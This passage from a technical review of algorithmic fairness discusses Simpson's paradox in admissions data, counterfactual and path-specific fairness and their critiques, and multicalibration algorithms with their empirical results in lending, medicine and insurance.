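| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

The overall admission rate is 14 percentage points higher for men, but women have the higher rate in four of the six departments. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. More than half of the men and 7 percent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Only the gap in department A, which favours women, is too large to put down to chance.

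These counts allow a rough split of the gap into a direct effect of sex and an effect of department choice. If women had kept their choice of department but faced the men's admission rates, 30.2 percent would have got in, almost the same as the actual 30.4 percent. By this measure the direct effect of sex is almost zero, and department choice accounts for the whole gap. If men had kept their choice of department but faced the women's admission rates, 51.6 percent would have got in instead of 44.5, a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour. The results differ because department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men, received 31 percent of the men's applications and only 6 percent of the women's. Bhadane and colleagues add that such averages can hide discrimination, because a department that favours men may cancel out one that favours women.

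Both calculations assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in the 1970s and suggested state of residence as a possible hidden cause. Suppose a department admits 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women from in state, and 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women from out of state. If three-quarters of its female applicants but a quarter of its male applicants live in the state, it admits 45 percent of each sex. The comparison by department looks fair, although the admission rate for women is 10 percentage points lower than for men with the same residence status.

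Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the six departments while allowing for such a hidden cause. For each department, they calculated the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, calculated the same share for women, and kept the larger. They did the same for rejections, then added the two numbers. If the total is above 100 percent for any department, sex must have affected admission directly. The total never exceeded 100 percent in a million draws from the distributions that fit the data. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

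The test could hardly have come out differently. The highest total is 32 percent, for department C. Even if that department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the total would have been only 44 percent, because most applicants of both sexes applied to other departments. The formula that Bhadane and colleagues give for the possible size of the direct effect is just as uninformative here. For department A, it shows only that being a woman could have lowered an applicant's chances by up to 84 percentage points or raised them by up to 80.

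Even a reliable split between direct and indirect effects would leave open the moral question of whether the indirect effect is acceptable. Kusner and colleagues are willing to treat department choice as the applicant's own free decision, which makes the indirect effect acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the same choice partly to social pressure on women. A university that accepted the second view might still decide that admissions are the wrong place to correct for that pressure.

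### Assumptions that data cannot check

Data alone rarely determine the graph and its equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not always single one out. Nobody can observe the same applicant both as a man and as a woman. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that an analyst must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

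Software can generate a candidate causal graph, but different programs generate different ones. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three procedures to the Adult income data. Paths that matter for fairness were visible, absent or unresolved, depending on the procedure.

Experts can disagree about the causal graph too. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) simulated two credit officers judging applicants from the German Credit dataset, using graphs that differed by a single arrow. The demographic parity gap was 59 points under one officer's model and 17 under the other's, and the two disagreed about 21.7 percent of the loans. The dataset has known flaws, but the result illustrates how a small disagreement about the graph can lead to large differences in the measured gap and in loan decisions. Output statistics computed directly from recorded decisions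 avoid this problem because two auditors with the same records get the same figures.

One response is to report a range instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race on a recidivism score. As department A shows, the range can be too wide to be useful. Kusner and colleagues have worked on another response, which is to make a model approximately fair under several competing graphs at once. Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors document their assumptions and accept "undetermined" as a legitimate finding, so that an institution does not treat an uncertain causal claim as settled.

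### Whether race and sex can be causes

A counterfactual about race requires a clear idea of what it would mean to change someone's race. The statistician Paul Holland's principle of "no causation without manipulation" is a reason to doubt that we have one, since nobody can assign a race to a person the way a doctor assigns a drug.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in 2020. A causal graph treats sex as a separate trait that has effects, such as a person's choice of department. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. If women's position in education and work is part of what being a woman means in a society, nobody can change either a person's sex or those facts in the model while holding the other fixed. On this view, the arrow from sex to department choice misdescribes the relationship, and better data would not correct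 the error.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making all of them together is not. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by studying perceived race, for instance by changing only the name on a job application.

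Changing the name on an application works well for testing direct discrimination, because the employer may respond differently while everything else stays the same. It doesn't measure how race affected the applicant's schooling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is therefore strongest against counterfactual fairness and indirect effects, which depend on what would have happened if the person had lived their whole life in another group.

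### When every decision maker would prefer another policy

Nilforoshan and colleagues also object to the results of causal criteria. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with a limited number of places. The college sees each applicant's race and test score. Its decision makers all want more graduates and either favour diversity or are neutral towards it, but they disagree about how much it matters.

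The team calculated the best admissions policy under several causal criteria. One was counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across races both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. For each criterion, another policy with the same number of places would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class, so every decision maker in the example would prefer it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the same happens for almost every possible distribution of applicants under counterfactual equalized odds, path-specific fairness and a related criterion.

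Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, forcing the college to admit everyone with the same probability. It requires that the applicants with the best chance of admission would have had the same chance, on average, in the other group. If they could have had any test score there, that average covers every kind of applicant in the other group. Nobody's chance is above the best one, so the average can equal it only if everyone in that group has that chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

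The lottery does not follow if changing a person's group always shifts the score by a fixed amount. The car insurer could set useful premiums because group membership always added 2 to a car's sportiness. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed shifts to be rare in practice.

The wider result gives little reason to return to output statistics, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove an analogous result for ordinary equalized odds. It also covers only decision makers who judge a policy by who gets in and who graduates, so it doesn't address an applicant who objects to any influence of race on the decision, whatever the outcomes. People who care mainly about outcomes would do better to choose a policy directly for its expected outcomes, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend for thresholds.

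### When the two approaches agree

Some causal criteria amount to group statistics. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the creators of counterfactual fairness, rejects this equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

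The original paper by Kusner and colleagues supports the narrower claim that demographic parity follows if the model can compute the background factors exactly from the observed data and those factors are independent of group. The car insurer meets both conditions, since its fair premium is $100U$ and aggressiveness has the same distribution in both groups. If the insurer could only estimate aggressiveness, its average estimate might differ between groups, so parity would not be guaranteed.

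A rule can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other. In the lending example with three paths, suppose the lender approves everyone over 40 and nobody else. Group membership does not affect age, so the rule is counterfactually fair, but it approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Now suppose half of each group is hard-working, and a lender approves only the hard-working members of group A and only the members of group B who are not hard-working. Approval rates are 50 percent in both groups, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. The "trivial change" would have to reorder the people within one group, which matters a great deal to them because it changes who is approved.

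Anthis and Veitch found in 2023 that which statistic matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data came about. Counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity if the recorded outcomes are a biased measure of the true ones. It corresponds to equalized odds if a person's outcome affects whether they appear in the data, and to calibration if their features do. Each match requires further assumptions about the causal graph. Their result suggests combining the two approaches by using causal knowledge about a task to help select the statistic, then using that statistic as the test. The selection guides do something similar when they recommend demographic parity for unreliable outcomes.

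### What each approach needs and what it can miss

| Approach | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output statistics | Decisions and groups, and usually recorded outcomes | A difference in how groups fare | The cause of the difference, and opposing influences that cancel out |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal model that includes background factors | Any influence of the sensitive feature on a person's result, including through proxies | The verdict itself if the model is wrong; it also forbids influences that many people accept |
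| Path-specific fairness and the three-part split | A graph, assumptions strong enough to estimate each path, and a judgement about which paths are fair | How much of a gap comes through each path | The size of each part if a hidden cause exists, and unfairness that averages out |

ABCFair leaves out causal methods, but Rosenblatt and Witter come closer to a direct test. They compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with three simple alternatives on several datasets. Two of the alternatives were better than all three algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Unlike the three algorithms, those two keep the order of individuals within each group. The experiment compares ways of reaching counterfactual fairness, so it does not show whether a lender or court should prefer counterfactual fairness to a group statistic.

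No real dataset records what would have happened to the same people in another group. The creators of a broader benchmark could therefore use simulated data with a known causal graph or assume a graph for real data. Either way, the ranking of methods would hold only for the graphs they chose, so they would need to repeat the comparison under several.

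## Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to match outcomes within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap, but it does not require any number to be equal across groups. It uses the same records as most output statistics and needs no causal graph. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this standard and a weaker one, multiaccuracy.

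### Two standards for scores

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the collection of groups, $f(X)$ an applicant's score and $Y$ the outcome, with 1 for repayment. A model is multiaccurate if, in every group $G$, the average score is within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the share who repay:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)-Y \mid X\in G]\,\big|\le\alpha \quad\text{for every } G\in\mathcal{G}.$$

It is multicalibrated if the same holds at each score $v$ within each group:

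$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)-Y \mid X\in G,\ f(X)=v]\,\big|\le\alpha \quad\text{for every } G\in\mathcal{G} \text{ and every } v.$$

The original definition uses each person's true chance of repaying in place of $Y$, which makes little difference in large groups. It also exempts up to a share $\alpha$ of each group, because some scores may belong to too few people to check.

Suppose every member of a group has a 50 percent chance of repaying, and a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average score matches the repayment rate, so the model is multiaccurate for this group, but it is not calibrated, because only half of the people who score 1 repay.

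Suppose half of the group have steady jobs and always repay, while the other half have no steady jobs and never repay. A model that gives everyone 0.5 is calibrated for the group as a whole. It fails multicalibration if the collection of subgroups includes the members with steady jobs, who score 0.5 but all repay. The redlining bank's scores would also fail with a large enough collection, provided that the bank's data could distinguish creditworthy applicants from the others.

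The collection usually contains every group that a simple rule can pick out. With ten yes-or-no features, rules that combine up to four of them, such as "women over 50 with a steady job", define 4,520 groups.

### Correcting the scores

A developer can start from an existing model or give everyone a score of 0.5. The algorithm sorts the scores into ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and treats each combination of a group and a range as a cell. It then repeats two steps:

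1. Search for a reasonably large cell in which the average score differs from the share who repay by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift every score in that cell by the difference.

It stops when it finds no such cell.

Suppose 100 women over 50 have a score of 0.5, but only 30 of them repay. Each score is 0.5 away from the outcome, so the squared errors add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25. The algorithm lowers the scores to 0.3, and the total becomes 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 21. In general, if $n$ people have the score $v$ and a share $r$ of them repay, then

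$$\text{total squared error} = n\,r(1-r) + n\,(v-r)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the score. Moving the score to $r$ removes the second term, which is 100 × 0.2² = 4 in the example.

Correcting one cell can make another less accurate, so the algorithm has to repeat its search. For example, lowering the scores of women over 50 also changes the average for women with steady jobs. The algorithm never returns to earlier scores, because every correction lowers the total squared error. If 10,000 applicants start with a score of 0.5, their total squared error is 2,500. Correcting a cell of at least 100 people with a gap of at least 0.1 lowers this total by at least 1. Since the total cannot fall below zero, the algorithm makes at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups the collection contains.

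The same arithmetic explains why, in theory, multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) adds the caveat that the corrected model may be more complex than the original. To score new applicants, the developer has to store the corrections and apply them one at a time, in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

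The formal guarantee is looser than the calculation suggests. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated model has an average squared error less than $6\alpha$ above the original's. With a tolerance of 0.05, this bound allows an increase of up to 0.3, which is more than the entire error of a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone (at most 0.25). The calculation also uses the true share who repay in each cell. In practice the algorithm estimates this share from a sample, so a correction may fit noise and make predictions for new applicants worse.

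Checking thousands of groups one by one is slow. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, avoid this by training a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the original model's errors. If the simple model succeeds, its rules identify people whose scores need correcting. Kim and colleagues tested this on face images, partly simulated medical diagnoses and incomes. Accuracy improved for minority groups even though the algorithm was not given group membership, because other features were correlated with it. Accuracy hardly changed for groups on which the original model was already accurate.

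### Accuracy within groups and equality between them

| | Parity on a statistic | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| What it constrains | Usually yes-or-no decisions | Scores |
| What it compares | Groups with one another | Each group's scores with its own outcomes |
| Which groups it covers | Usually a few, defined by sensitive features | Many overlapping groups, defined by any features |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, as part of reaching parity | The user, afterwards |
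| Whether the true probabilities satisfy it | Often not | Always |

The last row matters most for accuracy. If a lender knew everyone's true chance of repaying, its scores would be multicalibrated for every possible group, but decisions based on them could still violate parity. Kearns and colleagues also cover many overlapping groups when they extend parity to subgroups to prevent gerrymandering, but each group added to a parity requirement can increase its conflict with accuracy.

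Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company that equalised false positive rates might have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers. Under multicalibration, the company could not do that, nor could it rely on ancestry alone if other data can separate high-risk from low-risk customers within each population.

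Levelling down does not help a model achieve multicalibration either. If a lender made group A's scores less accurate, the model could stay multicalibrated only if the errors cancelled out in every cell.

### One score and three thresholds

Even with accurate scores, a lender must still choose a threshold to decide who gets a loan. In the lending example, the calibrated scores were 0.80 and 0.30 in group A, and 0.64 and 0.16 in group B. These scores are multicalibrated for the collection that contains A, B and everyone together. The table shows the results of applying different thresholds to them.

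| Threshold | Approved (A / B) | Repayers approved (A / B) | Defaulters approved (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% / 50% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 30% |
| 0.50 | 60% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% |
| 0.70 | 60% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 30% / 0% |

The scores are equally accurate whether the lender sets the threshold at 0.50 or 0.70. The decisions satisfy equalized odds at 0.50, but at 0.70 the lender rejects everyone in group B, including the 40 people who would repay.

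More groups or better data would not necessarily remove such gaps, because infra-marginality can make error rates unequal even when every score is a true probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts for two cities and conclude that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. Even if they are right, multicalibration does not determine how a lender or court should distribute loans or detentions.

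Like sufficiency, multicalibration conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. In *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) apply multicalibration to premiums, requiring that among customers who pay the same premium, average claims equal that premium in every group. So if two groups differ in average claims, their average premiums must differ too.

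### When the corrections help

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that fits scores to outcomes without reversing the order of the scores and does not use group membership. The table gives the worst group's error on a survey of medical care.

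| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

Multicalibration improved naive Bayes, which is often badly calibrated, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same gain. The other three models performed better without the original multicalibration algorithm. A newer algorithm reduced the neural network's error to 0.076, but the reduction was within the margin of error.

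The identical figures in the last column are suspicious. Accuracy is also the same in all four cases, at 83.5 percent. The setting with the lowest worst-group error probably reserved all the training data for corrections, leaving none for the underlying model. About 83 percent of people in the survey have a negative outcome, so the result is hardly more accurate than predicting a negative outcome for everyone. The uncorrected neural network was right 86.4 percent of the time. Low calibration error alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

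Reserving data for corrections is often necessary because a neural network may fit its training data so closely that few errors remain there to correct. When Hansen and colleagues trained a neural network on mortgage applications, its worst-group calibration error was lowest with 40 percent of the data reserved, but its accuracy was highest with 10 percent reserved. Reserving 40 percent instead of 10 percent lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. The theory doesn't account for this loss because it starts with a finished model and assumes enough fresh data to correct it.

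Correction helped more with images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests, including from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six, and for a model that detects toxic comments it did better than the multicalibration algorithm (0.032 against 0.043). Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first, because multicalibration algorithms depend heavily on their settings and finding good ones can take hours.

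### MCGrad at Meta

In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and other engineers at Meta (2025) report better results with their own algorithm, MCGrad. It trains decision trees on people's features and the model's current scores to find cells where the scores are wrong. It repeats this until the error on separate validation data stops falling. If the first round does not reduce that error, it leaves the model unchanged.

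In live tests on 27 of the company's models, the MCGrad version performed significantly better than the existing version for 24. The existing versions already used Platt scaling, which corrects scores by fitting an S-shaped curve to the outcomes. On a second platform with 120 models, MCGrad reduced log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, for 89 percent of the models and improved a measure that combines precision and recall for 77 percent.

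Tax and colleagues say that these results contradict Hansen's findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce predictive performance. The production results support them on performance but provide little evidence about isotonic regression, because the existing models used either Platt scaling or no correction. The results also cover only overall performance, so they do not show whether predictions improved for any demographic group.

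The evidence against isotonic regression comes from Tax and colleagues, who tested it on 11 public datasets using many of the same groups as Hansen and colleagues. For these groups, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 54 percent on average, and isotonic regression reduced it by 16 percent. However, Hansen and colleagues measure the size of the error, while Tax and colleagues measure the strength of the statistical evidence for it. For the same size of error, this evidence is stronger in larger groups. If half the members of a group repay and the scores are one percentage point too high, the error is about 20 standard errors in a group of a million people but less than one standard error in a group of a thousand. In a broader test that did not specify groups in advance, MCGrad's largest improvement (93 percent) was on a dataset with 3.2 million records, and its smallest (3 percent) was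 on the medical survey, which has about 11,000. MCGrad may therefore be removing errors that are real but small, and Hansen and colleagues' advice may still hold for smaller datasets.

The starting model matters too. The public tests started with logistic regression, so part of the gain in predictive performance may come from adding decision trees. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that ordinary training often leaves groups miscalibrated, but its starting models for tabular data were linear.

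In insurance, Denuit and colleagues find that multicalibration improves the accuracy of any candidate premium, and illustrate the method with motor insurance data. Accuracy improves because, as with the 100 women in the earlier example, bringing a group's price closer to its average claims reduces the error. For small groups, they suggest a credibility adjustment, an actuarial technique that gives less weight to a short claims record.

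A multicalibrated premium usually has to depend on the sensitive feature, which the law may forbid. Suppose men claim €500 a year on average and women €400, and no other information explains the difference. A single premium of €450 is too low for men and too high for women, but insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women the same since December 2012.

### When group membership is unknown

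A hospital or lender may not know its patients' or applicants' ethnicity. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, use a second model to guess who belongs to each group. If it is wrong for a share $e$ of people, and the main model's average squared error is MSE, then

$$\text{true violation} \le \text{violation for the guessed group} + \min\!\big(e,\ \sqrt{e\cdot\text{MSE}}\big).$$

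Suppose the guesses are wrong for 4 percent of people, the MSE is 0.16 and the violation for the guessed group is 0.01. The true violation is then at most 0.05. In experiments on census data and chest X-rays, correcting the scores for guessed groups reduced this upper limit.

A hospital learns much less from the limit about a small group than about a large one, because Bharti and colleagues multiply a group's average error by its share of the population. A violation of 0.05 means an average error of 10 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population. For a group of 5 percent, the same violation would allow an average error of 100 points, so it would rule out nothing.

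### Biased records and small groups

Multicalibration reproduces any bias in recorded outcomes. In the earlier hiring example, a prejudiced manager recorded only 40 of 60 qualified women as qualified. If an unbiased model gave all 60 a score of 1, the algorithm would lower their scores to 0.67 to match the records, and this correction would make the model unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data, and that past discrimination may justify preferential treatment even when predictions are accurate.

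Some flaws in the records are easier to handle. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate and correct calibration errors when, for example, a hospital has some confirmed cases of a disease and no diagnosis for anyone else. Suppose 10 percent of all patients have the disease, and 20 percent of the confirmed cases are women over 70 with a score of 0.5. Sick women in this cell make up 2 percent of all patients. If the whole cell makes up 5 percent, its true rate is 40 percent, so the score is 10 percentage points too high. But the hospital has to know the overall rate, and the confirmed cases must be typical of all cases. If doctors miss the disease more often in women, the corrected score will understate women's risk.

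Multicalibration is difficult for small groups even with perfect records. Hansen and colleagues excluded groups smaller than 0.5 percent of a dataset, or about 55 people in the medical survey. A group that size, split evenly across ten score ranges, has five or six people in each, so one more positive outcome changes the rate in that range by about 18 percentage points. In the sample-size guarantee by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data needed by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Adding more groups of the same size requires far less extra data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

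Someone also has to choose the collection of groups. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to name the groups they should protect and had no guidelines for doing so. With MCGrad, engineers list features instead, which is easier but still leaves out any group those features cannot identify.

### Comparing and combining it with parity methods

The main benchmarks do not compare multicalibration directly with methods that enforce parity. ABCFair omits multicalibration, and Hansen et al., Tax et al. and Jin et al. compare it only with uncorrected models and other methods for improving scores. A direct comparison would need to report the parity violations of the final decisions and the calibration errors of the scores. It would also need to cover several decision thresholds, since parity can hold at one and fail at another.

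Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn multicalibrated scores into decisions that meet a chosen fairness constraint, even when groups intersect. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that the same parity method produced fairer decisions when the model was calibrated first. That experiment used ordinary calibration, so whether multicalibration would help more is still untested.
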